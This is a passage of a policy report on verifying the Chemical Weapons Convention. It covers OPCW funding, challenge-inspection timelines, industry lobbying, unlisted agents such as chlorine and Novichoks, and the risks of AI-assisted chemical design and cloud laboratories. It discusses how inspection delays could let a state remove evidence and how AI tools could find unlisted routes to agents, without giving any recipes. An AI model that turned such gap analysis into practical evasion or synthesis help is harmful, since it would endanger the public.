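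Late declarations add to the problem. By the end of March 2026, 101 States Parties had declared their activities for 2024, 25 of them after the March 2025 deadline. For activities in 2025, 72 met the deadline, down from 76 the year before. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists Belgium's declaration for 2024 as one day late and Kuwait's as almost a year late. A day's delay hardly matters, but a year's delay means the OPCW has been choosing sites to inspect from old information.

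### Paying for the inspectors

Industry inspections in 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days, equivalent to about ten people working 220 days a year. A real inspectorate needs many more people to cover training, preparation and other missions. The whole organisation has an annual budget of €83 million, which also pays for work on old weapons and alleged attacks, and for help to member states.

In November 2026 a quarter of that money was missing, largely because the United States had not paid its contribution in full (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told staff that the organisation would pause operations in December to take stock. In a letter published in September, arms control experts put the unpaid American contribution at $17 million (Erath, 2026, *Time To Fund the OPCW*). The OPCW's financial advisers had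 already warned that it might have to cancel or postpone routine inspections, which they called an "unprecedented circumstance".

When funding runs out, the treaty's thresholds stay the same and companies must still submit declarations, but inspectors can no longer check whether the declarations are true. One large contributor can cause this by withholding its money, without leaving the treaty or voting to weaken it.

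### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only sites that governments have declared. For a hidden plant, or a suspicious building inside a military base, the treaty offers the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that any State Party can demand in any other. The timetable in US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X*, together with the rules in Article IX, works like this:

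1. The accusing government names the site, the suspected breach and the information behind its suspicion. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, must vote to do so.
2. The Director-General tells the accused country which site inspectors want to see, at least 12 hours before they arrive in the country. No member of the team may come from either the accusing or the accused country.
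3. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the accused country must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Inspectors may later examine departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars.
4. The country takes the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours. If they disagree about the boundary, they can negotiate there for up to 72 hours more. While they talk, inspectors may take air, soil and waste-water samples outside the perimeter.
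5. The country must let the team inside no later than 108 hours after it arrived. The inspection itself can last 84 hours, or longer if the country agrees.

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access. The site can cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. If it refuses full access to a room, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. Restricting the analysis protects secrets, but it could also make inspectors miss an agent that isn't on any schedule.

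With the minimum 12 hours' notice, a country can take up to 120 hours to admit the inspectors, the same five days an ordinary OCPF gets before a routine visit. But someone is watching the exits for most of that time, which makes it hard to remove a production line, though less hard to remove documents or a small quantity of agent.

No State Party had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, more than 28 years after the Convention took effect, according to the OPCW. Political risk explains this better than the voting rule, under which an accuser needs only 11 Council members who will not vote to block the inspection. An accuser must hand over information that may reveal how its intelligence services work. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused government used the delay to clean up, that government can claim that the inspectors cleared it. It may also demand an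 inspection in return.

Governments also have easier options, such as asking each other for explanations, making public accusations or inviting the OPCW onto their own territory. Ukraine invited the OPCW in 2024 after a reported chemical attack near the front line. The OPCW collected evidence, and two laboratories found CS, a tear gas, in a grenade and soil samples. Such visits can help establish that an attack took place, but they do not give inspectors access to the suspected attacker's factories.

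Almost three decades without a challenge inspection have probably made the first one harder to request. A request would now look like an extraordinary accusation rather than the serious but familiar step it would be if inspections were common. The United States has accused other members of violations without using the procedure, and Cuba has done the same over the American base at Guantanamo Bay.

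The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some governments from building secret plants. Nobody can tell how often, because the record would show no challenge inspections whether the threat worked or not. The OPCW rehearses these inspections so that it can carry one out. Part X also lets a government ask in advance whether the inspectors are ready to go, and in December 2026 the answer would depend partly on whether the OPCW could pay to send them.

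## Winning the chemical industry's cooperation

OPCW inspectors do much of their work inside private factories, so the system needs companies to report honestly and admit inspectors willingly. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, recounts that part of the American chemical industry made poison gas in the First World War and then successfully lobbied the Senate against ratifying the Geneva Protocol. The United States did not ratify that ban until 1975. By 1997, however, the industry's main trade association was lobbying the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, a much stricter treaty under which foreign inspectors would visit its members' plants.

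### From the Vietnam War to the Geneva talks

The Vietnam War did a lot to change chemical manufacturers' minds, because the public outcry over napalm and Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin, convinced them that military work could seriously damage their image. Students protested when Dow Chemical's recruiters visited their campuses, and Monsanto's share of the legal settlement over Agent Orange came to about $83 million.

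The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose roughly 180 members owned more than 90% of US chemical capacity, began supporting talks on a global ban in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. The industry no longer made chemical weapons, so it had no sales to lose. It expected to do better by helping to shape a treaty than by waiting for governments to present a finished one. It also saw that supporting a ban would help its reputation and that opposing one would badly damage it.

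For some years this support involved little work. Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, did more to bring the two sides together. Its workshops included visits to chemical plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States in the late 1970s, according to *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp 2012). *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990) dates the industry's real interest to 1986 and 1987, when the Geneva talks sped up and a treaty suddenly seemed within reach.

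In October 1987 the CMA's board formally backed the treaty and set up a group of senior executives from ten large companies to meet US officials regularly. But the board also wanted protection for confidential information, opposed any widening of the planned industry inspections, and said that no routine system could be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions.

Companies were also turning down military business. In 1990 Occidental's chemical subsidiary refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for new nerve-agent shells.

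### The Canberra conference

In March 1989 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, announced that Australia would host a conference of governments and chemical companies. He wanted it to address trade in precursors and equipment that could help a country make chemical weapons. Many developing countries disliked the idea because they saw export controls as a way to deny them technology, and some might have stayed away. Australia therefore made support for the treaty the theme instead.

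About 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra that September, including representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. The industry pledged, jointly and for the first time, to work with governments for a global ban. Bernauer notes that it also asked for a treaty that would protect free and non-discriminatory trade in chemicals, which most developing countries also wanted.

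Some associations also promised to police themselves. The CMA announced a voluntary programme under which 175 firms would report suspicious orders to the government and keep records of sensitive exports. The conference also led to an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators.

Industry support made a treaty easier to write and ratify, but it probably did not decide whether there would be one. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, gives more weight to political change in the Soviet Union. Until the late 1980s, Moscow rejected the kind of inspections that Western governments considered essential, and goodwill from Dow or Monsanto could not have made up for that.

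### What the industry changed in the text

The Office of Technology Assessment credits the Geneva forum with several provisions that made inspections less intrusive and protected companies' information. But the industry's boldest proposal, which the CMA and its foreign counterparts made to negotiators in June 1991, was to allow random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical agents or their precursors, not just plants that handled listed chemicals.

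This reversed the CMA's 1987 position, largely for competitive reasons. Most plants that made the listed chemicals were in Western countries, so inspecting only those plants would have burdened mainly Western firms. Random inspection of a much larger group of plants would spread the burden and make it riskier for a government to hide a weapons programme in an ordinary factory. In return, the companies wanted procedures that protected their legitimate business interests.

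The negotiators widened the system considerably, but the present rules for plants that make unlisted chemicals cover less than the companies themselves had offered. The US government liked the industry's proposal at first, then pushed for a narrower definition after realising that the proposal would expose sensitive military sites to routine visits. Some developing countries also wanted to shield their young chemical industries.

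The effect of the trial inspections is harder to determine. By the early 1990s governments had carried out more than 40 of them at military and civilian sites. The CMA's supporters counted seven full trials at American chemical plants, and *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) reports that the association concluded these had revealed no extensive burden. The White House fact sheet *Industry, business support CWC* (1997) presents them as successful tests of the safeguards against espionage and unreasonable searches. Both accounts come from the campaign for ratification, and neither names a clause that negotiators rewrote because of a trial. The trials may have done more to reassure companies than to change the treaty.

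### What the companies got

The industry worried most about losing trade secrets. The basic recipes for most bulk chemicals are public, so a company's advantage often lies in details such as a better catalyst, a slightly different temperature or the order in which workers add the ingredients. An inspector who understood chemistry could learn a good deal by walking around the plant.

The treaty protects confidential information through a separate annex and through facility agreements, which set the rules for inspecting a particular site. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in April 1997 that his staff would ask a company which rooms, procedures and data it wanted to keep private, then negotiate an agreement that kept inspectors away from them. The United States could also reject individual inspectors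 before they arrived.

Managed access has a more military origin. The United States at first demanded challenge inspections of any place at any time. Britain proposed letting the accused country offer alternatives to full access, such as observation from outside a building or samples taken around it. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Rebarber, 1994) describes how the United States eventually dropped its demand and accepted the British approach. The Office of Technology Assessment considered protecting national security secrets a much greater problem in the talks than protecting commercial ones. Chemical companies thus benefited from rules that governments wanted for their own bases.

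Companies also got the advance notice, time limits and yearly caps on routine visits described earlier. These made it unlikely that inspectors would come often enough, or stay long enough, to disrupt production.

The treaty was also supposed to hold foreign competitors to similar rules. American firms already faced strict export controls, and the CMA's president, Frederick Webber, told senators that the treaty would make other countries do what the United States was already doing. The treaty only partly achieved this. In 2008 the ICCA, the chemical industry's world body, complained in *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* that more than half of States Parties still lacked the necessary national laws. Countries also set different limits, from zero to 80%, on how much of a listed chemical a mixture could contain before controls applied.

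Ratification would also spare American exporters the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members, which were designed to push reluctant governments into joining. The CMA warned that staying out could cost as much as $600 million a year in export sales, although the White House described a similar figure as two-way trade. The sum was only about 1% of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports, but the companies that stood to lose it had a strong reason to lobby for ratification, since one Senate vote could remove the threat.

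### The Senate fight of 1997

The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, was its leading opponent. His committee had recommended approval in the previous Congress, subject to seven conditions, in *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, but the full Senate had not voted. The argument over American business peaked in the spring of 1997, when the treaty was about to take effect.

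In March a CMA executive reaffirmed the industry's "unwavering support" for the treaty at a lunch for business leaders in New York, and said that senators always seemed surprised to hear it from a chemical lobbyist. Helms was unimpressed, and at the hearing on 15 April he pointed out that the CMA represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. He also quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, who had argued that big companies cope well with regulation, which helps them keep out smaller rivals. On that view, the CMA's support was no evidence that the treaty was good for business in general.

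Reinsch gave much lower estimates. About 2,000 plant sites would have to file declarations, and more than 90% of them would fill in a three-page form that did not require them to say which chemicals they made. About 140 firms would have to report in more detail, and inspectors would visit about 40 commercial sites a year. He seems to have been closer to the truth, since the whole world now has fewer declared sites than the number of American companies in the critics' highest estimate. Still, a government can require more of its firms than the treaty does, as Britain's does.

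Some of the business witnesses had misunderstood what the treaty covered. Wayne Spears, who made plastic pipe fittings and employed 1,100 people, said uncertainty about the treaty was holding up a large expansion of his factories. Senator Joe Biden replied that routine inspections would not apply to Spears. The oil refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock expected to report its chlorine, ammonia and sulfuric acid, none of which is on the schedules. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, denied opposing the treaty and said its members were unlikely to be affected, according to *Business backs the CWC*, a collection of statements from supporters.

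Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, made a much better case. He supported the treaty's aim and did not think the paperwork too burdensome. But his company made speciality chemicals in small batches, using methods it had developed itself and did not license. He said an inspector who watched one of its reactors could learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst and ingredients, and the secret "would be gone forever". Makers of bulk chemicals had less to fear, he said, because anyone could buy their technology. This helps explain why companies in the same industry could disagree about the same inspection.

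Biden answered that an inspection of Dixie was very unlikely. As many as 1,800 companies made enough unlisted chemicals to have to report them, and visits were capped at 20 a year, so each company had roughly a 1% chance of being inspected in a given year.

Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had experimental evidence that supported the critics. In a government-sponsored mock inspection, a team took samples outside a building where a company made rocket propellant. Analysis of the samples revealed the propellant's ingredients and much about the process, all of it classified. She argued that managed access would not have helped, because nobody had needed to go inside. Reinsch replied that the Defense Department had developed procedures to control what the inspectors' equipment revealed, but Bailey said that an inspector could secretly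 take a sample away and analyse it elsewhere.

Bailey had shown that a leak of trade secrets was possible, but experience since then suggests that leaks have been rare. After 11 years of inspections, ICCA reported no major problems with the way the OPCW protected business information. This isn't proof, because a company might never find out that an inspector had stolen its secrets. Inspectors also rarely take samples, which helps protect companies from the risk Bailey described.

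The third dispute was over whether inspections would violate the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) warned that Americans might have to submit to inspections without a warrant or probable cause. Four years earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had reported that some lawyers doubted courts would accept the simpler warrants proposed for routine inspections. If an owner refused entry for a challenge inspection, a criminal search warrant would be needed, and getting one might require the accusing country to reveal its intelligence.

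But the treaty lets governments respect constitutional rights during challenge inspections. If an American court refused a warrant, the owner could keep the inspectors out without putting the United States in breach. Reinsch promised that the government would always get a warrant when a company did not consent, and the American bill to carry out the treaty included warrant procedures. These protections answered much of the critics' objection, although they also gave a guilty owner another way to delay a search.

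The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention: Issues for Congress*.

### What made support cheap

Chemical companies could easily support the ban itself because they had no sales to lose and needed to repair their reputation. The contrast with the 1920s suggests that the lack of sales mattered a lot, although public attitudes had also changed a great deal since then.

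Neither of these conditions explains why companies accepted inspections of their lawful products. It helped that inspectors would visit so few plants. Of the roughly 20,000 chemical plants in the United States, about one in ten would have to file a declaration, and about one in 500 could expect a visit in any given year.

The industry's cooperation has lasted, but it has limits. In the 2016 speech *ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, American Chemistry Council president Dooley, speaking for the world industry, told the treaty's members that support for the Convention was a condition of joining ICCA. He also questioned whether the OPCW's work on chemical safety and security fell within its mandate.

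ICCA's 2008 paper described routine inspections as a way to build confidence rather than to detect violations, and said that governments should pursue suspected violations through challenge inspections instead of making routine ones tougher. That is a reasonable reading of the 1992 bargain. But no government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so in practice the industry was defending the limits on the only inspections its plants receive.

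### The biological protocol that failed

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 ban on germ weapons. It would have required countries to make declarations and accept visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk while doing little to catch cheats. *The Relationship Between Scientists, Industry and US Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (2007), a conference paper, studies this rejection alongside the Senate's 1997 approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

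Some of the same companies had a stake in both the chemical treaty and the biological protocol. The American associations of drug makers and biotechnology firms appear on the White House's 1997 list of groups that supported the chemical treaty, yet the drug makers resisted routine visits under the protocol. Many of these firms could easily support the treaty because it exempted plants that made unlisted chemicals by biological processes, but they would have been the protocol's main target.

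They also had more valuable secrets to protect. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a new drug in the 1980s took 12 years and about $194 million to develop, compared with 10 years and $25 million for a new pesticide. Biological samples can also reveal more than chemical ones. A rival may need only a few cells of a company's specially bred microbe to grow its own supply, whereas a drop of solvent gives at most clues about how to make more.

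The American decision was partly about trade secrets, but Washington also wanted to protect its research on defences against germ weapons. It also doubted that visiting inspectors could tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant, since both might use the same equipment. The collapse therefore does not prove that industry opposition alone can defeat an inspection system.

The comparison with drug companies helps show which condition mattered most for inspections. Drug companies did not sell germ weapons and, like chemical companies with nerve gas, did not want to be associated with them. Unlike chemical companies, however, they would have had inspectors looking at the most valuable part of their lawful business. An AI developer whose best-selling model also had a listed capability would be in much the same position.

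## Dealing with dangerous chemicals that are not on the lists

Declarations, inspections and the industry's cooperation all depend on the schedules, and they do little about a chemical that governments never listed or a stock that a government never declared. Four cases since 2013 show how these gaps arise. The general purpose criterion made the conduct illegal in all four, but routine industry inspections uncovered none.

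### Chlorine in Syria

In 2014, the year after Syria joined the Convention, the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate reports of attacks there with chlorine, sarin and sulfur mustard, as Kelle recounts in *The CWC at 25* (2023). Sarin and sulfur mustard are on Schedule 1, but chlorine is not on any schedule.

Chlorine's absence from the schedules made no difference to the law, because the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine on Saraqib, where the gas affected 12 people they could name.

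Routine inspections could not have helped, because even the broad rules for plants that make unlisted organic chemicals do not cover chlorine, which contains no carbon.

Investigations after the attacks produced evidence, but slowly and against strong opposition. The Fact-Finding Mission could say whether an attack had happened but not who was responsible. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW body to name the attackers, and it implicated both government forces and insurgents. Three Russian vetoes ended its work in November 2017. In June 2018, OPCW members voted to have the organisation identify attackers, over the objections of Russia, Syria and a few others. The resulting team published its fifth report in January 2026, on a cylinder dropped from a helicopter on 1 October 2016, more than nine years earlier.

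The main penalty within the OPCW was also late and fairly mild. In April 2021 the Conference took away some of Syria's membership rights, including its vote. It restored the vote in July 2026, after the Assad government fell, according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026). The criterion gave investigators a clear legal basis for their findings, but the attacks continued for years after the first investigation began.

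### The weapons Syria hid

In the second Syrian case, the Assad government left some of its nerve agents and the munitions built to deliver them out of its 2013 declaration. The Convention required Syria to declare both, so the lists were not at fault.

The OPCW had suspected this since 2014, but it learned much more once a new government let its teams travel around the country. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes 20 sites that inspectors visited between March 2025 and March 2026, out of more than 100 that may have been involved in the weapons programme. A sample from one site contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another showed signs of nerve agents. Inspectors collected about 6,000 documents, and the Syrian authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages. Even so, the 19 questions about Syria's declaration that were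 open when the Assad government fell remained unanswered.

The largest find came soon afterwards. On 26 May 2026 the OPCW disclosed that its staff and the Syrian authorities had uncovered a cache of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). The cache included rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the findings a "momentous discovery".

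Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so they had little chance of finding these weapons. A challenge inspection might have found them, but no country asked for one. The discoveries came after a change of government, which brought access, documents and former weapons experts who were willing to talk.

Inspectors could arrive too late even when the government cooperated. In August 2025 some of those experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the authorities to leave them in place. Security problems delayed the visit until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors at the scrapyard saw parts that might have come from gas cylinders.

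### Tear gas in Ukraine

CS, the tear gas that OPCW laboratories identified in samples from Ukraine, is not on the schedules either, since no riot control agent can be. Article I separately bans using such agents as a method of warfare, so this case does not depend on the general purpose criterion alone.

By March 2026 the OPCW had made three visits at Ukraine's request and confirmed CS in several battlefield samples. The Director-General told the Executive Council that allegations against both sides were increasing. Russia had asked for a visit of its own in July 2025, and eight months later the two sides were still discussing the legal and technical details.

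An inspection before the war would have revealed very little. Article III requires governments to tell the OPCW which riot control agents they hold, but not how much of each. Crates of CS grenades in a police depot are lawful equipment, and they become prohibited weapons only when someone takes them to the front.

The OPCW also lacks the power to say who used the gas, because its mandate to identify attackers covers only Syria. The Director-General said member states would have to decide case by case whether to extend that mandate to other countries. Ukraine can investigate itself with technical help from the OPCW, but other governments will find it easier to dismiss findings from one side in a war.

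### The nerve agent in Salisbury

Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, although Russia denies ever having researched or produced them. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but deliberately kept them off the Convention's schedules. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments wanted to protect their intelligence sources and feared that publicising a new class of nerve agents would help other countries make them. A former chemist in the Soviet programme published the structures in 2009, which removed much of the case for secrecy, but the schedules did not change for another 11 years.

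On 4 March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Two police officers also fell ill. In late June Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, from nearby Amesbury, found a discarded perfume bottle containing a Novichok agent. Sturgess sprayed it on her wrists and later died. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers with the attack on the Skripals, and Russia denied involvement.

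The CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a set of daily conference reports, notes that the Salisbury poison was not on any schedule but that using it to harm people was still prohibited. According to Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), the OPCW's laboratories confirmed that the molecule matched the one Britain had identified, and the OPCW described it in its report simply as a toxic chemical, without needing to call it a Novichok.

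Inspectors might not have found the Novichok earlier. The amount in a perfume bottle is far below any threshold in the Convention. Britain accused Russia of having failed for years to declare weapons development programmes dating from the 1970s, and inspectors do not routinely visit undeclared laboratories. They might have missed the agent even if they had sampled the right place. After governments had agreed to list the Novichoks, Costanzi and Koblentz were still urging the OPCW to update its database of chemical signatures and to train and equip inspectors to test for them.

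### How governments change a schedule

The attack persuaded governments to amend the schedules for the first time since the Convention took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* makes this much easier than amending the treaty itself. An ordinary amendment fails if a single country votes against it, and every country that votes in favour must then ratify it. A change to the schedules needs no ratification and goes through these steps:

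1. A State Party sends its proposal and supporting information to the Director-General, who passes them on to all the other members.
2. The Director-General has 60 days to assess what the change would mean for the Convention and how it works.
3. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that members adopt or reject it.
4. Members then have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation becomes the decision.
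5. If any member objects, the Conference decides at its next session. It tries to reach consensus first, and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting.
6. The Director-General notifies all members of the result. An approved change takes effect 180 days later, unless the Council or the Conference has chosen a different period.

If no one objects, a proposal can take effect in about a year, even if the Council takes all the time it is allowed. One country can delay a change until the next annual Conference by objecting, but it cannot veto the change.

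### From proposal to law in 600 days

After Salisbury, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two large families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia made a rival proposal for five additions, the first two of which were narrower versions of those families. The dates below come from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) and *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019), and from accounts by Costanzi and Koblentz and the CWC Coalition. Day counts start from each proposal's submission.

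| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 (day 59) | 29 January 2019 (day 60) |
| Council's recommendation | Adopt, 14 January 2019 (day 90) | Reject, 25 February 2019 (day 87) |
| Objection | Russia, 9 April 2019 (day 175) | Burundi, 9 April 2019 (day 130) |
| Conference's approval | 27 November 2019 (day 407) | 27 November 2019 (day 362) |
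| Notification | 10 December 2019 (day 420) | 10 December 2019 (day 375) |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 (day 600) | 7 June 2020 (day 555) |

The sponsors submitted the joint proposal seven months after the Salisbury attack, and it became law almost 20 months later. The schedules therefore took 27 months to cover the chemical used in the attack.

The OPCW's staff and Council met every deadline, sometimes on the last possible day. Russia's objection, which arrived five days before the joint proposal would have become final, caused most of the avoidable delay. Without the objection, the two families would have joined Schedule 1 in about October 2019, eight months earlier than they did.

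Russia used those months to bargain. At the end of April it offered to merge the two proposals, but the sponsors of the joint one refused. The main obstacle was the fifth Russian addition, because the OPCW's staff had concluded that the chemicals in it did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia dropped it in September, and in November the Conference approved everything else by consensus. Russia's successful additions included two families of carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. Each side got chemicals connected with the other's past onto the list, which may have helped them agree while OPCW members were bitterly divided over Syria.

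Novichok attacks were already illegal, but the amendment brought the new chemicals under the Schedule 1 rules on declarations, inspections and trade.

The long, public process of amending the schedules also gives countries time to remove what they want to hide. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that a country did not have to declare a facility for the new chemicals if it had dismantled the facility before the amendment took effect. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it of the Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the first Novichoks were developed. Russia linked the demolition to the destruction of its declared stockpile, which it had completed the year before, and may not have been trying to avoid a declaration.

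The new entries were also incomplete. In August 2020, two months after they took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a domestic flight. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden, and two working for the OPCW, identified a Novichok that the amendment did not cover. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that Schedule 1 still omitted related agents.

Navalny survived that poisoning but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments announced that a different poison had killed him, a toxin found in a South American frog that was not on the schedules either. Russia disputed their account. The Director-General replied 16 days after the announcement that a toxin used to kill is still a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory, so the Convention covered it without an amendment.

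### The 2021 decision on drugs in aerosols

Governments can also respond to a new danger by agreeing on what the general purpose criterion means. They did this for drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics, which police could release as an aerosol to knock out a crowd. A government could claim that the treaty allowed such use because law enforcement is a permitted purpose.

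Russia had done something similar in October 2002, when its special forces released such chemicals into a Moscow theatre where armed attackers were holding hostages. The siege ended, but the chemicals killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. The OPCW's scientific advisers later explained that the method is dangerous because an aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and a dose strong enough to work quickly leaves little margin for safety.

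On 1 December 2021 the Conference decided that using these drugs as aerosols is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) does not restrict other permitted uses, so hospitals are unaffected. The Conference also asked the scientific advisers to keep the subject under review. The decision had 52 sponsors, according to the OPCW's announcement of the vote. It passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, and China and Russia voted against it.

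Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained to TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, many of them used in farming and medicine. His complaint has some merit, because companies cannot declare an unnamed chemical and customs officers cannot stop one. But a list would have been a poor solution, because it would have placed controls on thousands of useful drugs, and a chemist could have evaded it by making a chemical that was not on it. Police can understand that they may not spray a crowd with anaesthetic without a list of every chemical the rule covers.

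The decision works less well on governments that reject it. Russia said that it contradicted the Convention. The decision also has no inspection regime, so other countries would probably learn of a violation only after someone had used the drugs.

### AI and the number of possible poisons

People discovered the chemicals in all these cases without AI. Software could now suggest many more, and much faster.

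In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues first drew wide attention to this possibility by adjusting a commercial drug-discovery model to propose harmful molecules. It generated tens of thousands that it predicted would be very toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them and wanted to warn other scientists. The experiment relied on a specialised model and on people who knew how to adapt it. Since then, chemical design tools have become much more widely available, and some suppliers do little or nothing to check who uses them.

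The OPCW's response so far is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by 15 experts from universities, industry and the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board. They worked throughout 2025 and published it the following March. The report is advice to the OPCW and does not bind its members.

The group describes two weaknesses in the lists. One is that thousands of chemicals similar to known agents may be just as deadly but fall outside current controls. The group does not show how it reached this number, and nobody has measured how toxic most of these chemicals are. The number is still plausible, given how many chemicals a single Schedule 1 family covers. Listing whole families of chemicals may make the problem more manageable, if governments can write the new entries broadly enough to cover the dangerous chemicals without restricting too many useful products.

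The second weakness concerns precursors. Chemists increasingly use AI to plan how to make a molecule, and the group warns that such tools could find ways of making known agents from chemicals that are on no schedule. It calls these gaps "blind spots" in the inspection system. They could be harder to deal with than new poisons. A weapons maker who used only unlisted precursors would not appear in the declarations, and listing those precursors might not be practical if they had large lawful markets, which is also why chlorine is unlisted.

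### Laboratories that anyone can use from a distance

The group pays particular attention to automated laboratories. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment at the provider's site. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. The group cites a study by the research organisation RAND that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories.

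Cloud laboratories let customers design a chemical and have it made elsewhere. Governments have traditionally looked for weapons programmes partly by watching who buys precursors and equipment, but these customers may buy neither. The Convention's thresholds would not help much, because a laboratory producing a few grams of an unlisted chemical is far too small for a government to have to declare it, and the customer may live in another country.

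Remote laboratories could also make misuse easier to detect, because they can log every instruction and check every customer, whereas a chemist working alone in a garage leaves few records. Persuading 15 providers to screen their orders would also be easier than watching every private laboratory in the world. Much depends on whether the providers start screening before the market grows and newcomers begin competing on convenience.

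### What the working group recommends

The group makes 16 recommendations. Half concern the OPCW's own capacity to use AI, including hiring data scientists, training inspectors in simulated chemical plants and using software to process declarations and spot inconsistencies. Such software could be quite useful, given how many inspections end with a request to correct a declaration. Other recommendations would help member states, for example by pairing countries that have a lot of AI expertise with countries that have little.

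The recommendations most relevant to misuse are about watching and persuading people:

- The OPCW should keep an up-to-date list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to those that do not check their users, and encourage them to manage the risks.
- It should monitor automated laboratories and run exercises to see how people might misuse them.
- It should draw up warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of questions on chemical design platforms or anonymous access for sensitive work.
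- It should build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals.

None of the 16 recommendations is for governments to amend the schedules or restrict an AI model. The group says the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it can approach a software company but cannot inspect one. Carrying out even the modest recommendations costs money, which the OPCW is short of.

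The most ambitious recommendation is for the OPCW to use AI to map chemicals related to known agents, including new ways of making them. This could help governments list a family of chemicals before anyone uses it. The OPCW could also predict a new agent's chemical signature, so that laboratories would recognise it the first time it appeared. The Salisbury poisoning shows why that would be valuable. Even now, little public information exists about the chemicals that governments added to Schedule 1 in 2020.

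But such a map would be extremely useful to a poisoner. Western governments faced a similar choice over the Novichoks in the 1990s, when listing the agents would have meant publicizing them. The OPCW could keep the map secret and use it only to prepare its laboratories. Customs officers and chemical companies would then not know what to look for, so the map would do more to improve the response to an attack than to prevent one.

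### How far a predicted molecule is from a weapon

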